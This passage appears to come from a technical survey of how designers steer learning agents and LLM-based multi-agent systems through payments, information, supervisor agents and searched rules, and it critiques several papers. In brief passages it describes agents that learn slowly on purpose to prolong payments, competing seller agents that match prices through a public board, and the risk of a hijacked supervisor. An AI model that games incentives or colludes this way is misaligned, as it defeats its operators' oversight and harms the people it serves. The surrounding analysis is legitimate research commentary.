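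No rule can do better than that in the long run, but participants had only ten learning steps. Under the proportional rule, a participant with an endowment of $e$ gains $0.6e$ from raising the contributed fraction from 0 to 1. At the experiment's step size, the fraction rises by only $0.06e$ per step, so a participant with an endowment of 0.3 would raise it by 18 percentage points in ten steps. The learned mechanism produced higher welfare than the proportional rule and three others, which it can only have done by getting participants to contribute sooner.

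Balaguer and colleagues then tested the mechanism on 236 groups of four people, recruited online and paid according to their results. Each group played one game with equal division and then two games with different mechanisms, each lasting ten rounds. The mechanism trained on artificial learners again produced the highest welfare.

It's encouraging that a policy trained on simple gradient learners worked with people, who surely learn in some other way. But random choices replaced those of players who dropped out, and the researchers discarded 39% of responses for this reason, so many of the remaining players were partly responding to random choices. The game was also short, with only one decision per round. A tax system that people could study and discuss for years would be a harder test.

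### When the designer doesn't know how the agents learn

The Good Shepherd can train on thousands of new groups, but a designer with one real population gets one attempt and may not know how its agents learn. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents Under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) treats steering such a population as a control problem, in which the designer uses extra rewards to control the agents' joint policy.

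They assume that the agents are *Markovian*, which means that their next policy depends only on their current policy $\pi_t$ and the rewards they face, apart from chance:

$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid \pi_t,\ r + u_t).$$

Here $r$ is the agents' own reward, $u_t$ is the *steering reward* that the designer adds at step $t$, and $f$ is the learning rule. The steering reward is non-negative and bounded. The agent in the river example is Markovian, but Carissimo and colleagues' drivers are not, because they relied on old estimates of travel times that can't be inferred from their current routes. A no-regret learner may also use its whole history, so the Markovian assumption covers different agents from the no-regret assumption in the previous section.

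The designer knows the game but not $f$. It has a list $F$ of possible learning rules that includes the true one, and a simulator for each. It looks for a strategy that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\text{goal}(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{cost}(\pi_t, u_t)\Big].$$

The goal term scores the agents' policy after $T$ steps, for example by their total payoff. The cost term is what the designer expects to pay at each step, and $\beta$ sets how much the goal matters compared with the cost.

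The strategy has to take past steps into account because they contain the only evidence about $f$. Suppose the designer wants to move the river agent from one hour to three in a single update. The designer must offer a price of $2/s$, which is 10 for a fast learner with $s = 0.2$ and 40 for a slow one with $s = 0.05$. If the designer offers 40 to the fast learner, it jumps to nine hours. A small test offer of 1 would move the fast learner to 1.2 hours and the slow one to 1.05. The designer can tell them apart from the size of the offer and how far the agent moved. Once the designer knows $f$, it needs only the current policy.

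Huang and colleagues prove that the best strategy for this objective is Pareto optimal in cost and distance from the goal across all the learning rules on the list. If the agents can be steered close to the goal under every rule on the list and $\beta$ is large enough, the strategy does so whichever rule is true. The $\beta$ that the proof requires is very conservative. For two agents, 500 steps, payments of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, it is 100,000 even for a single known rule, whereas weights of 20 and 70 were enough in their experiments.

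They also show when close steering is possible. In one common learning rule, natural policy gradient, an agent multiplies its probability of choosing action $a$ by $e^{\alpha A(a)}$ and rescales, where $A(a)$ is the action's advantage over the agent's average reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. To move a hunter from choosing stag 10% of the time to 90%, the designer must raise the odds of stag 81-fold. With $\alpha = 0.01$, stag's reward must exceed hare's by a total of about 439 over the run, or an average of 0.88 per step for 500 steps. The designer can pay a lot for a short time or less for longer. With enough time and large enough payments, it can reach any target from any starting point at which every action has some probability.

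In their first experiment with an unknown rule, two agents played a stag hunt and learned at an average rate of either 0.7 or 1.0. Huang and colleagues trained one strategy for each rate and a third that kept track of how likely each rate was. Success means ending within 0.01 of the goal:

| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
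| Built for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Built for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Works out which they are | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The third strategy saved money on fast learners. But a designer who mainly wanted reliability would do better to treat every agent as slow, which cost about 13% more on average and almost never failed.

A larger experiment had ten agents, some of which learned more slowly when the designer paid them above a threshold, as if to prolong the payments. Each agent could be one of three types, with a low threshold, a higher one or none, which makes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible combinations. Small payments would not reveal the types, since all agents behave normally below their thresholds. A strategy trained to identify the types got nearly all of them right within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. After those 30 steps,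 the designer steered the agents about as well and as cheaply as if it had known their types from the start.

That is a partial answer to agents that exploit a payment scheme, but these agents were greedy only in ways the designer had already listed. An agent that exploited the payments in another way would violate the method's assumption. The objective also measures only the policy at the end of the run. The ten agents had no rewards of their own, so they had no reason to change back when the payments stopped, but drivers steered to the even split on the Braess network would return to the shortcut.

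The method can work with less information than the theory assumes. In a stag hunt on a grid, the agents were image-processing networks with thousands of parameters, and the designer saw only their recent moves. The agents learned to hunt the stag together when steered, but went for hares otherwise.

### Estimating the payments first

If the designer has no list of possible learning rules, they can measure the incentive needed to change the agent's choice. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes a two-phase mechanism for a principal and a single agent whose actions affect them both.

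In the first phase, the principal estimates the smallest transfer that would make the agent choose each action in each state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the most the agent can earn in the long run after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the transfer is

$$\tau(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a).$$

The principal finds it by binary search, much like the payment tests in the stag hunt, holding each offer fixed over many episodes. In the second phase, the principal runs its own learning algorithm on its reward minus the estimated transfers.

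This leads to the action with the highest welfare, even though the principal maximises only its own net reward. Suppose an agent gains 5 from a fast road and 2 from a cleaner detour, while the principal loses 6 to pollution on the fast road and 1 on the detour. Their combined payoff is −1 on the fast road and 1 on the detour. A transfer of 3 is the minimum needed to get the agent to take the detour, and it leaves the principal with −4 there, compared with −6 on the fast road. The principal gains 2 from the switch, the same as the gain in welfare, because the transfer equals what the agent gives up. In practice the principal should offer slightly more than its estimate of the minimum transfer, since the agent is indifferent at exactly 3.

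Helou's theorem shows that the average welfare loss goes to zero if the agent has low regret and keeps visiting every state. The length of the first phase and the accuracy of the estimates depend on how fast the agent learns. If its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the principal could, for example, use around $T^{0.8}$ episodes for tests and estimate the transfers to within $T^{-0.35}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 63,000 test episodes out of a million and an error of 0.008.

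The paper's definition of low regret should compare the agent with the best policy given the transfers, because the argument depends on that comparison. The paper instead uses the policy that would be best without any transfers, so an agent could satisfy the definition by taking the fast road forever and ignoring every offer.

The two-phase mechanism is also untested. Helou's simulation includes the fast road and the detour, but the principal pays a fixed, precalculated subsidy for the detour. This subsidy reduced pollution and raised welfare, which supports using subsidies but doesn't test the two phases. Despite the paper's title, the theorem covers only one agent. With several agents, the payment needed to persuade one would change as the others learned.

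### How much the designer must know

The methods in this section exchange one kind of knowledge for another:

| Method | What the designer knows about the agents | Practice it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradients (Yang and colleagues) | Their parameters and learning steps, or a fitted model | None before the run |
| Best-response payments (Wei and colleagues) | Their whole decision problems | None, if the payments are calculated in advance |
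| Good Shepherd with gradients (Balaguer and colleagues) | Their full learning process | Thousands of new groups |
| Good Shepherd without gradients (Balaguer and colleagues) | Only the results of what they do | Millions of new groups |
| Steering Markovian agents (Huang and colleagues) | The game and a list of possible learning rules | Simulators for every rule |
| Two-phase mechanism (Helou) | A bound on regret | A long test phase with the real agent |

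Nearly all of them also let the designer change the agents' rewards. A designer without that power can influence a learner only by acting in the same environment, as the Good Shepherd did in the two-player games. For example, a city might send its own buses down a road to keep a driver off it.

Suppose the city gains 1 when the driver stays off the road and loses an amount equal to the share of its buses it diverts there. An impatient driver leaves once a quarter of the buses use the road, and a patient one only at three-quarters. The city can get 0.75 from the first driver and 0.25 from the second. These are its *Stackelberg values*, the most it can get from each driver by committing to one fixed mix of actions and letting the driver respond.

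If the city doesn't know which driver it faces, it may never get this value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that no strategy works against every no-regret learner when the learner's payoffs are unknown, even if there are only two possible sets of payoffs. In the bus example, the city might test the driver by diverting half the buses. An impatient driver can stay on the road throughout the test, as a patient one would, and the city then diverts three-quarters of the buses for the rest of the run. The driver's average regret still goes to zero if the test is a vanishing share of the run. If the city lengthens the test to prevent this, and the driver really is patient, the city loses a fixed share of the run to the test.

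Under mild conditions, a designer who knows the payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value, so the obstacle is learning them. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that a good enough estimate is sufficient. The city should divert slightly more than a quarter of its buses, so that the impatient driver clearly prefers to leave. A larger margin above a quarter wastes buses, but a smaller one lets the driver take longer to learn. If the driver's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the city loses about $T^{-1/4}$ per round with the best margin, not counting the loss from estimation. The bonus in the stag hunt has the same rate for the same reason.

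The city can make the estimate if it knows how the learner updates its behaviour. If a driver with two options always shifts towards the one that would have been better in the last round, the city can tell from each shift which option that was and find the threshold by binary search. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also cover a common family of learning rules with known step sizes, where the city can infer the payoffs from the size of each shift, up to differences that don't affect the learner's choices.

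Even when a designer can learn the best commitment, doing so can take far too long. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is *mean-based*, meaning it rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Such a learner weighs the whole past, so a designer testing a new commitment may have to outweigh all the earlier rounds. If each test has to last as long as all the previous ones combined, twenty tests take about half a million times as long as the first. In the same game, the designer needs only polynomially many rounds against learners with a stronger guarantee, which rules out any gain from always replacing one action with another.

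A designer who knows both the payoffs and the learning rule can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing its actions over time, and the extra gain grows in proportion to the length of the run. But Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that finding such a plan is hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions against a mean-based learner, even if it may randomise in every round. In zero-sum games, however, the designer can come close to the best sequence by best-responding to the learner's current strategy in each round.

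This worst-case hardness result covers games whose number of actions grows with the length of the run. It applies only to a designer who wants the best possible sequence. A designer who settles for the best fixed commitment can calculate it by solving a few small linear programs.

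## Steering language-model agents through information and intervention

An operator who rents language models from another company usually can't change their rewards, because nobody is training the models while they work. The agents still adapt, because a language model's output depends on its *context*, the text it is given. So the operator can influence them by changing the information they see or by sending them messages while they work.

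Small changes in context can greatly change how an agent behaves. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024), in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, had copies of Llama 3 70B play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. An agent told only that both players had cooperated in the last round cooperated in all 100 trials. When the prompt added that the agent and its neighbours had "rarely" cooperated in the past, it defected in all 100. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will rely less on prompts as they start training agents for teamwork. An operator who doesn't own the model will still be able to steer it only through context.

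### Who sees whom

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ask how much agents should see of each other. Ten copies of qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, play a game together for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. After each round, every agent sees its own history and an anonymous summary of how the group did. A manager can add links, each of which shows one agent what another did in earlier rounds, but not what it earned. The manager sets the links once, after the first round. Ten agents allow 10 × 9 = 90 links, and the experimenters tested random networks with 0, 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 and 90 links, with 12 runs of each game at each link count.

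They measured welfare as the agents' total payoff, with later rounds counting for less:

$$W = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{20} 0.95^{\,t-1} \sum_{i=1}^{10} u_i^t\Big].$$

The table gives the results with no links and with all 90 links. The last column is the rank correlation between welfare and the number of links.

| Game | What each agent chooses | No links | 90 links | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
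| Bandit | A safe 10, or paying 8 to try an unknown option that is worth 24 | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Sum guessing | A number from 0 to 50, so that all ten add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | A safe 12, or a stag worth 20 to each hunter if all ten join | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | How many of 20 tokens to put in a pool, which the game multiplies by five and splits equally | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
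| Threshold public goods | How many of 20 tokens to give to a project that pays the group 400 a round once it has 800 | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| El Farol | A bar worth 10 if at most six agents go and −2 if more do, or staying home for 1 | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

In the first three games, doing what the others do broadly helps the group, and more links were associated with higher or unchanged welfare, though the stag hunt's small correlation could easily be due to chance. In the last three, what attracts each agent can hurt the group, and more links were associated with lower welfare. In the public-goods game, a token in the pool returns 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the agent that gave it. The scores in that game correspond to average contributions of about 13 tokens with no links and 6 with all of them. These results qualify the claim Hao and colleagues make in their survey that full observability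 improves collaboration.

Ilami and Heydari explain the pattern by *behavioural coupling*, meaning that agents react to the particular peers they observe, so whatever the group is doing spreads faster. In the public-goods game, when an agent's observed peers had given 10 tokens more, the agent gave about 4 more in the next round. This coupling could equally have spread generosity, but with this model it spread low contributions, and nobody could have deduced that from the rules of the game.

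The evidence is suggestive but limited. With six games, a split this clean into two groups of three would occur by chance one time in 20. The trend can also reverse within a game. In the threshold game, welfare fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and fell again at 90. The experimenters also chose the payoffs after pilot runs so that information could affect outcomes, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about games in general.

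### Ten agents and one bar

El Farol, another version of Arthur's bar problem, shows why coupling can lower the group's score so much when there is congestion. In the best round, six agents go to the bar and four stay home, for a total of 64 points. If each agent tosses its own coin to decide, five go on average, the bar is overcrowded in about 17% of rounds, and the group averages about 40 points.

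Now suppose all ten see the same thing and react the same way, so that everybody goes in half the rounds and nobody does in the other half. Average attendance is still five, but the group gets −20 when everyone goes and 10 when everyone stays home, an average of −5. No agent goes more often than before, and the whole loss comes from the agents all making the same choice at once.

The real groups did poorly even without links, earning about 15 points a round. With all 90 links they earned 9.7, slightly less than if nobody had ever gone to the bar.

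How the links caused this drop is less clear than the coupling theory implies. An agent was about 10 percentage points less likely to go if all the peers it observed had gone the round before than if none had. For peers it couldn't observe, the difference was 46 points. Every agent already knew the total attendance from the public summary, and the agents seem to have synchronised mostly by responding to that total. From the links, they mainly learned which peers had gone. The further loss may have come from how the agents read a longer, more detailed prompt, much as the presentation of past traffic changed the routes that Goodyear and colleagues' agents chose.

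### Which links and which facts

With the number of links fixed at 40, the shape of the network mattered only in the three games where links did harm. Ilami and Heydari compared a network with a few well-connected hubs, one where every agent had the same number of links, a well-mixed one, and a "barbell" of two tight groups joined by a bridge. In all three games, welfare was highest in the hub network and lowest in the barbell, where it was 13% to 33% lower. Clusters usually protect cooperation in evolutionary models, because cooperators in a cluster earn more and others copy them. The agents in this study could see their peers' actions but not their earnings, so they couldn't copy the successful ones. In the public-goods game, even the hub network scored 8,870, compared with 9,299 without any links.

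But the number of links is a crude measure of information. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, from the same laboratory, 20 agents played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 20 rounds. Agents that always saw only the previous round cooperated 62% of the time. Adding the neighbourhood's overall record raised this to 76%, but adding each partner's individual record cut it to 11%, apparently because agents wouldn't forgive an early defection. When a manager trained by reinforcement learning chose what each agent saw in each round, cooperation reached 88%. These are averages over ten runs, but the gap between 76% and 11% is large, and both figures come from adding information to the same free-riding game.

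### A supervisor that watches for drift

A designer can also wait until the agents go wrong and then tell them so. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, aim to correct *goal drift*, in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal even though each action looks reasonable by itself. In one of their examples, a search agent must identify an actress in order to answer a question. Its first search finds her, but it runs three more searches about the same film. In a team, a verifier may keep rejecting correct answers because its job is to let nothing doubtful through.

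Their *steering agent* is a second language model that supervises the first, which they call the executor. It sees the question, everything the executor has done and how many turns remain. After every step, it first makes a quick judgement about whether the executor's next action could strongly affect the result. It doesn't write out an answer. The program reads the probabilities the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" and computes a priority

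$$v = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}.$$

The operator sets a threshold $\tau$, and the steering agent intervenes with probability $p$, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{v/(1-v)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}.$$

If $v = 2/3$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the odds of intervening are $2/4 = 1/2$, so it intervenes one time in three. The operator can change how often it intervenes by adjusting $\tau$, without retraining.

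To intervene, the steering agent reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences, which might name the exact search to run next. The executor sees the note, along with an instruction to follow it, for only one action.

*AgentTether* (2026) supervises agents without training a policy to do so. It measures how far an action's meaning is from the agent's current intent, and intervenes most readily when the action is destructive. This should catch an agent about to delete the wrong files. It might miss an agent's fourth search about the same film, because the search is close in meaning to the question the agent is trying to answer.

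### How the steering agent learns when to speak

Shen and colleagues train both decisions by trying out alternatives. They take a moment from an earlier run and have the steering agent write four different notes. The executor finishes the task twice after each note and twice without one. The score is again F1, this time computed from the words the executor's answer shares with the correct one. Training changes only the steering agent's parameters. The method resembles C3, which replaced one message and reran the rest of the team.

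Let $\bar R_j$ be the average score after note $j$ and $b$ the average score without a note. Training rewards a note according to how far $\bar R_j$ lies above the mean of the four note averages and $b$. Including $b$ is meant to favour notes that score higher than no note, but it doesn't guarantee this. If the notes average 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 and $b$ is 0.6, the mean is 0.2, so training reinforces the first note even though sending no note would have scored higher.

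For the quick judgement, the steering agent learns to rank moments by

$$q = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} |\bar R_j - b|,$$

which is how much the notes changed the score, for better or worse. A moment at which all four notes lower the score by 0.4 therefore ranks above one at which all four raise it by 0.3. Chance also raises $q$. If the executor succeeds half the time whatever the note says, and the score is all or nothing, two runs per note give an average $q$ of 0.375. The measure finds moments when the outcome is still open, and relies on the notes being good.

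Other work supports the general idea of choosing when to intervene by the effect an intervention would have, rather than by how badly things are going. In one comparison in *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), a supervisor had a regret of 0.513 when trained to predict failure and 0.094 when trained on the net value of intervening, which, unlike $q$, distinguishes help from harm.

### What steering gains and costs

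Shen and colleagues compared steering with two common forms of supervision. In one, a planner writes advice before the executor starts, and in the other, a verifier checks the final answer and can reject it up to three times. All three methods used the same supervising model, Qwen3-8B, and the same training method. Without supervision, the executor, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average score of 42.7 across seven sets of questions and took 6.4 turns per question.

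| Supervision | F1 before training | F1 after training | Executor's turns after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 43.7 | 45.9 | 8.8 |
| Verification | 41.6 | 44.9 | 6.8 |
| Steering | 44.5 | 49.4 | 6.2 |

The trained steering agent intervened an average of 0.93 times per question. A version trained only to imitate notes that had helped scored 44.1, no better than before training. The trained agent worked with executors it had not been trained with, raising the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 15.8 points and that of Phi-4 by 5.9. On harder questions that required searching the open web, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.3% on one benchmark, but average accuracy on another stayed at 49.5%.

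The turn count excludes the steering agent's work. A quick judgement takes 0.3 seconds and an intervention takes 30 seconds, so one intervention per question adds about half a minute. When the steering agent intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.1 points, but the executor waited half a minute at nearly every step.

At that frequency, the supervisor nearly does the task itself. It is a newer and slightly larger model than the executor, and it is prompted to name exact searches. Shen and colleagues don't report how well the supervisor would answer the questions alone, so some of the 17 points may come from using a better searcher rather than from correcting drift.

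### Steps and handovers

In a second experiment, the steering agent supervised a team of five: a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. It saw only the *handovers*, the finished work that one agent passes to the next. It could let a handover through, attach a note for the recipient, or send the work back to be redone.

| Steering of the team | F1 | Interventions per question | Agents' turns |
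|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at every handover | 35.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 |
| Trained, limited to about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
| Trained, at every handover | 47.8 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

Watching handovers is harder because by the time a searcher submits its work, it may already have wasted its searches, and the supervisor can only comment or ask for more. The untrained steering agent mostly did the latter, and the team took more than twice as many turns to reach worse answers. Training fixed this on average, but the gains came from questions that need several facts. On one such set, the score rose from 38.8 to 56.9. On two of the three sets of simple questions, steering at every handover lowered the score by about three points.

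The team also did no better than the single searcher, which scored 42.7 without notes and 49.4 with an average of less than one note per question. For these tasks, a designer free to choose would use one agent and monitor its steps.

Watching handovers has two advantages. The supervisor needs only the messages agents send each other, which their owners may be willing to share even if they would not share a full record of the work. It can also hold a message until it has decided whether to let it through. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* warns that a correction in the wrong place can be destructive, because agents further along carry on with outdated assumptions. Stopping a bad plan before it reaches the searchers avoids this problem, because they have not yet formed assumptions based on it.

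### Agents with different owners

All the agents in Ilami and Heydari's study used the same model and prompt. Such agents probably herd more than a mixed population would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model began a programming project together, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic expects agents outside experiments to vary more, because their models and contexts will differ, but still to behave much more alike than people do.

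Giving agents more information can also help with one model and hurt with another. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models in trading, bargaining and auctions, with each agent pursuing its own gain. They varied what agents knew about each other's private valuations, not about past actions. When trading agents learned the other side's exact values instead of just a ranking, their total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum with GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% with Claude Sonnet 5. The rules were identical, so a designer can't tell from the game alone whether to disclose more.

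Results were more consistent in auctions, where agents did worse when they knew each other's exact values. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 40. If the seller knows about the 80 and asks for 75, while the buyer knows about the 40 and bids 45, they lose a trade worth 40. With exact values, the gains of Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. Mixing models didn't remove the problem. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four different models with each other, all six pairs did worse with exact values, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. But in trades with ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models, since good exchanges were harder to find without them.

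Agents with different owners might also get round limits on information. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, competing sellers that could not message each other still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. To prevent this, an operator would have to control everything the sellers could see, and their owners would have good reason to get information from other sources.

### How much control becomes central

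A supervisor that approves every handover is hard to distinguish from a central controller. De La Fuente and colleagues' definition of a decentralised system excludes any central authority that supplies global information. It would rule out the five-role team once that team has a steering agent, and probably also Chen and colleagues' system, where a manager decides what each agent sees in every round. Ilami and Heydari's manager exerts less central control, because it sets the links once and then leaves the agents to act on their own.

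A supervisor's control depends on how often it acts and what it may do. If it writes one note per question, the executor still makes most of its own decisions. An editor like the one in *MAS-Gate* (2026), which can order work to be redone and change the workflow, has more power than a supervisor that only writes notes.

Some of the usual objections to a central controller are weaker here. The steering agent has to consider only the next step, not every combination of actions. If it stops working, the operator can let all messages through, and the team's performance returns to 42.5. However, a bad supervisor is worse than none, as the untrained steering agent showed. A hijacked one would be worse still, because the executors have instructions to follow its notes. An operator can limit the damage by making the supervisor easier to check. *Learn then Bet* (2026) confines its monitor to readable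 combinations of conditions and controls its false-alarm rate.

Whether anyone can install a steering agent depends on who owns the system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three cases. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can put a supervisor anywhere. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, they would first have to decide whose goal the supervisor serves and which messages it may read or reject. In open environments, such as the public internet, no authority can make an agent accept a note, and an agent that obeyed notes from strangers would be easy to hijack.

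## Searching for the agents' rules instead of writing them

An operator who rents language models can also give them written rules before they start. A program can find these rules by generating many sets, simulating a group of agents under each, and keeping the sets with the highest $G$. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, from February 2026, calls its version of this method Constitutional Evolution. A *constitution* here is a list of prioritised rules in ordinary language that every agent reads in its prompt. When several rules apply, the agent follows the one with the highest priority.

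### A society on a small grid

Six agents share a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. All of them run on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Three of the agents need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. An agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn. It can move, gather, deposit, send a message, give something away, steal or attack, and an attack kills its target a quarter of the time. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so an agent can save itself by depositing more or by keeping others from depositing as much.

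The experimenters scored each run by

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C).$$

$P$ is the average progress on the two projects and $V$ is the share of agents alive at the end. $C$ is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. Since the Overseer always removes four of the six agents, $V$ can't exceed 1/3 and $S$ can't exceed 0.6. Every constitution in the main comparison except a deliberately hostile one kept the remaining two agents alive, so they all earned the same 0.1 for survival. In practice, the score mostly measured how much the agents built.

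### How the search works

In the best run, the search began with the hostile constitution, which told agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves. Each iteration then had four steps:

1. The program picks a parent constitution, usually one with a high score but one time in ten at random.
2. GPT-OSS-120B reads the parent's rules, its score, its productivity and its conflict rate, and writes a revised constitution.
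3. The program simulates the society twice under the revised rules and averages the scores.
4. It files the result in a table of 64 cells, arranged by number of rules and by score. A new constitution enters if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant, so short and long constitutions can both survive.

Three populations, each of ten constitutions, evolved in parallel. Every five iterations, the best two constitutions in each population moved to the next population, which spread good rules without letting one mediocre idea take over everywhere. One run with a single population got stuck on rules that made agents broadcast constantly, and never scored above 0.255. Two other such runs reached 0.364 and 0.536, while the two runs with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. But a run with three populations tests three times as many constitutions per iteration, so the extra attempts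 may explain the difference.

In the best run, fighting stopped after one iteration. Rules for choosing which resource to fetch raised the score to 0.517 by iteration 18, and a rule to deposit resources before doing anything else raised it to 0.577 in iteration 23.

### Seven rules and very little talk

The experimenters compared the result with three other constitutions, running each ten times:

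| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Be helpful, be harmless, be honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution scored 123% higher than the vague principles, which is the study's headline gain, and 67% higher than Claude's rules. Its ten runs include the two used to select it, which averaged 0.577, so the other eight must have averaged about 0.551. Luck in those two runs therefore explains little of its lead.

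In order of priority, the evolved rules tell an agent to:

1. deposit any resource its team needs immediately;
2. keep its deposits above those of the lowest teammate;
3. gather when it isn't carrying anything useful;
4. head for whatever its team lacks most;
5. give surplus resources to teammates;
6. broadcast only when it finds a square with at least two needed units;
7. never attack or steal unless another agent has just attacked it.

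Social actions are messages and gifts. Agents with the vague principles treated honesty as a reason to keep announcing things. One agent carrying wood spent its turn broadcasting where it had found the wood instead of depositing it. The experimenters argue that agents with the same precise rules can predict each other and don't need to talk. A simpler explanation is that sending a message takes a whole turn in this world. If agents could talk without using a turn, rules that discourage talking would have less of an advantage in the search.

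The productivity figures don't fit the published description of the world. An agent gathers one unit per turn, and after the Overseer's removals the six agents have only 180 turns between them. Even if they never moved or deposited anything, they could gather at most 180 of the 300 units, but 91% productivity requires about 273 units. The simulator must differ from its description. The ranking may still be right, since all the constitutions were presumably tested in the same simulator, but readers can't check the size of the gains.

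The comparison with Claude is also weaker than it looks. The experimenters write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes only the game, not the formula for $S$. Claude had one attempt and saw no results, while the search used about 180 simulations. The 67% gain is therefore better evidence that testing and revising rules helps than that evolution beats a careful designer.

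### One model redesigns another's work

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) searches for programs rather than rules written in ordinary language. A language model, which we call the policy writer, writes a Python program that controls every agent in a game, then revises it a few times based on how the agents did.

In an earlier study, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), Gallego designed the policy writer's feedback by hand. In Clean Up, the reward falls if too few agents are cleaning or too many, so the reward alone doesn't show which is happening. Too few cleaners leave the orchard bare later in the game, and too many make the rewards unequal. Adding measures of these two effects to the feedback raised the agents' total from 1.79 to 2.75 points per step when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs.

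In the May system, Claude Opus 4.6 takes over this design work as a coding agent. It edits the policy writer's prompt, feedback and library of helper functions, as well as settings such as the number of revisions. After each edit, it runs the whole process and keeps the change only if the global objective improves. It can't change the simulator, the scoring or the safety checks on the programs.

Gallego tried two objectives, the agents' total points per step and the worst-off agent's total over 1,000 steps. In this version of Clean Up, ten agents each pay 1 point whenever they clean. In the other game, Gathering, four agents can share apples or knock each other out temporarily to take more. Each searched result in the table is an average of two runs:

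| Game and policy writer | Objective of the search | Points per step | Worst-off agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None (starting design) | 1.93 | −159 |
| | Total points | 3.20 | −211 |
| | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |
| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None (starting design) | 0.86 | −151 |
| | Total points | 3.12 | −196 |
| | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 179 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None (starting design) | 2.04 | 412 |
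| | Total points | 2.49 | 582 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None (starting design) | 0.03 | 0 |
| | Total points | 2.52 | 576 |

When the search maximised total points in Clean Up with Gemini, the average agent earned 320 points while the worst-off lost 211. The best program made the lowest-numbered agents clean permanently. When the search maximised the worst-off agent's total, the best program made agents take turns. Agent $i$ cleans at step $t$ if

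$$(i + \lfloor t/50 \rfloor) \bmod 10 \in \{1, 4, 8\},$$

so three agents clean at any time, and each does six of the twenty 50-step shifts. This cost only about 1% of the total. In Gathering, the agents all bear the same costs, and dividing up the territory was enough to make them both productive and nearly equal.

Gallego also used a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, to write the policies. In Clean Up, searching for policies that maximised the worst-off agent's total produced 1.71 points per step, compared with 0.87 when the search maximised the overall total. This result comes from only one run per objective. Similarly, the drivers in Kwon and colleagues' study had shorter commutes when their objective included equality.

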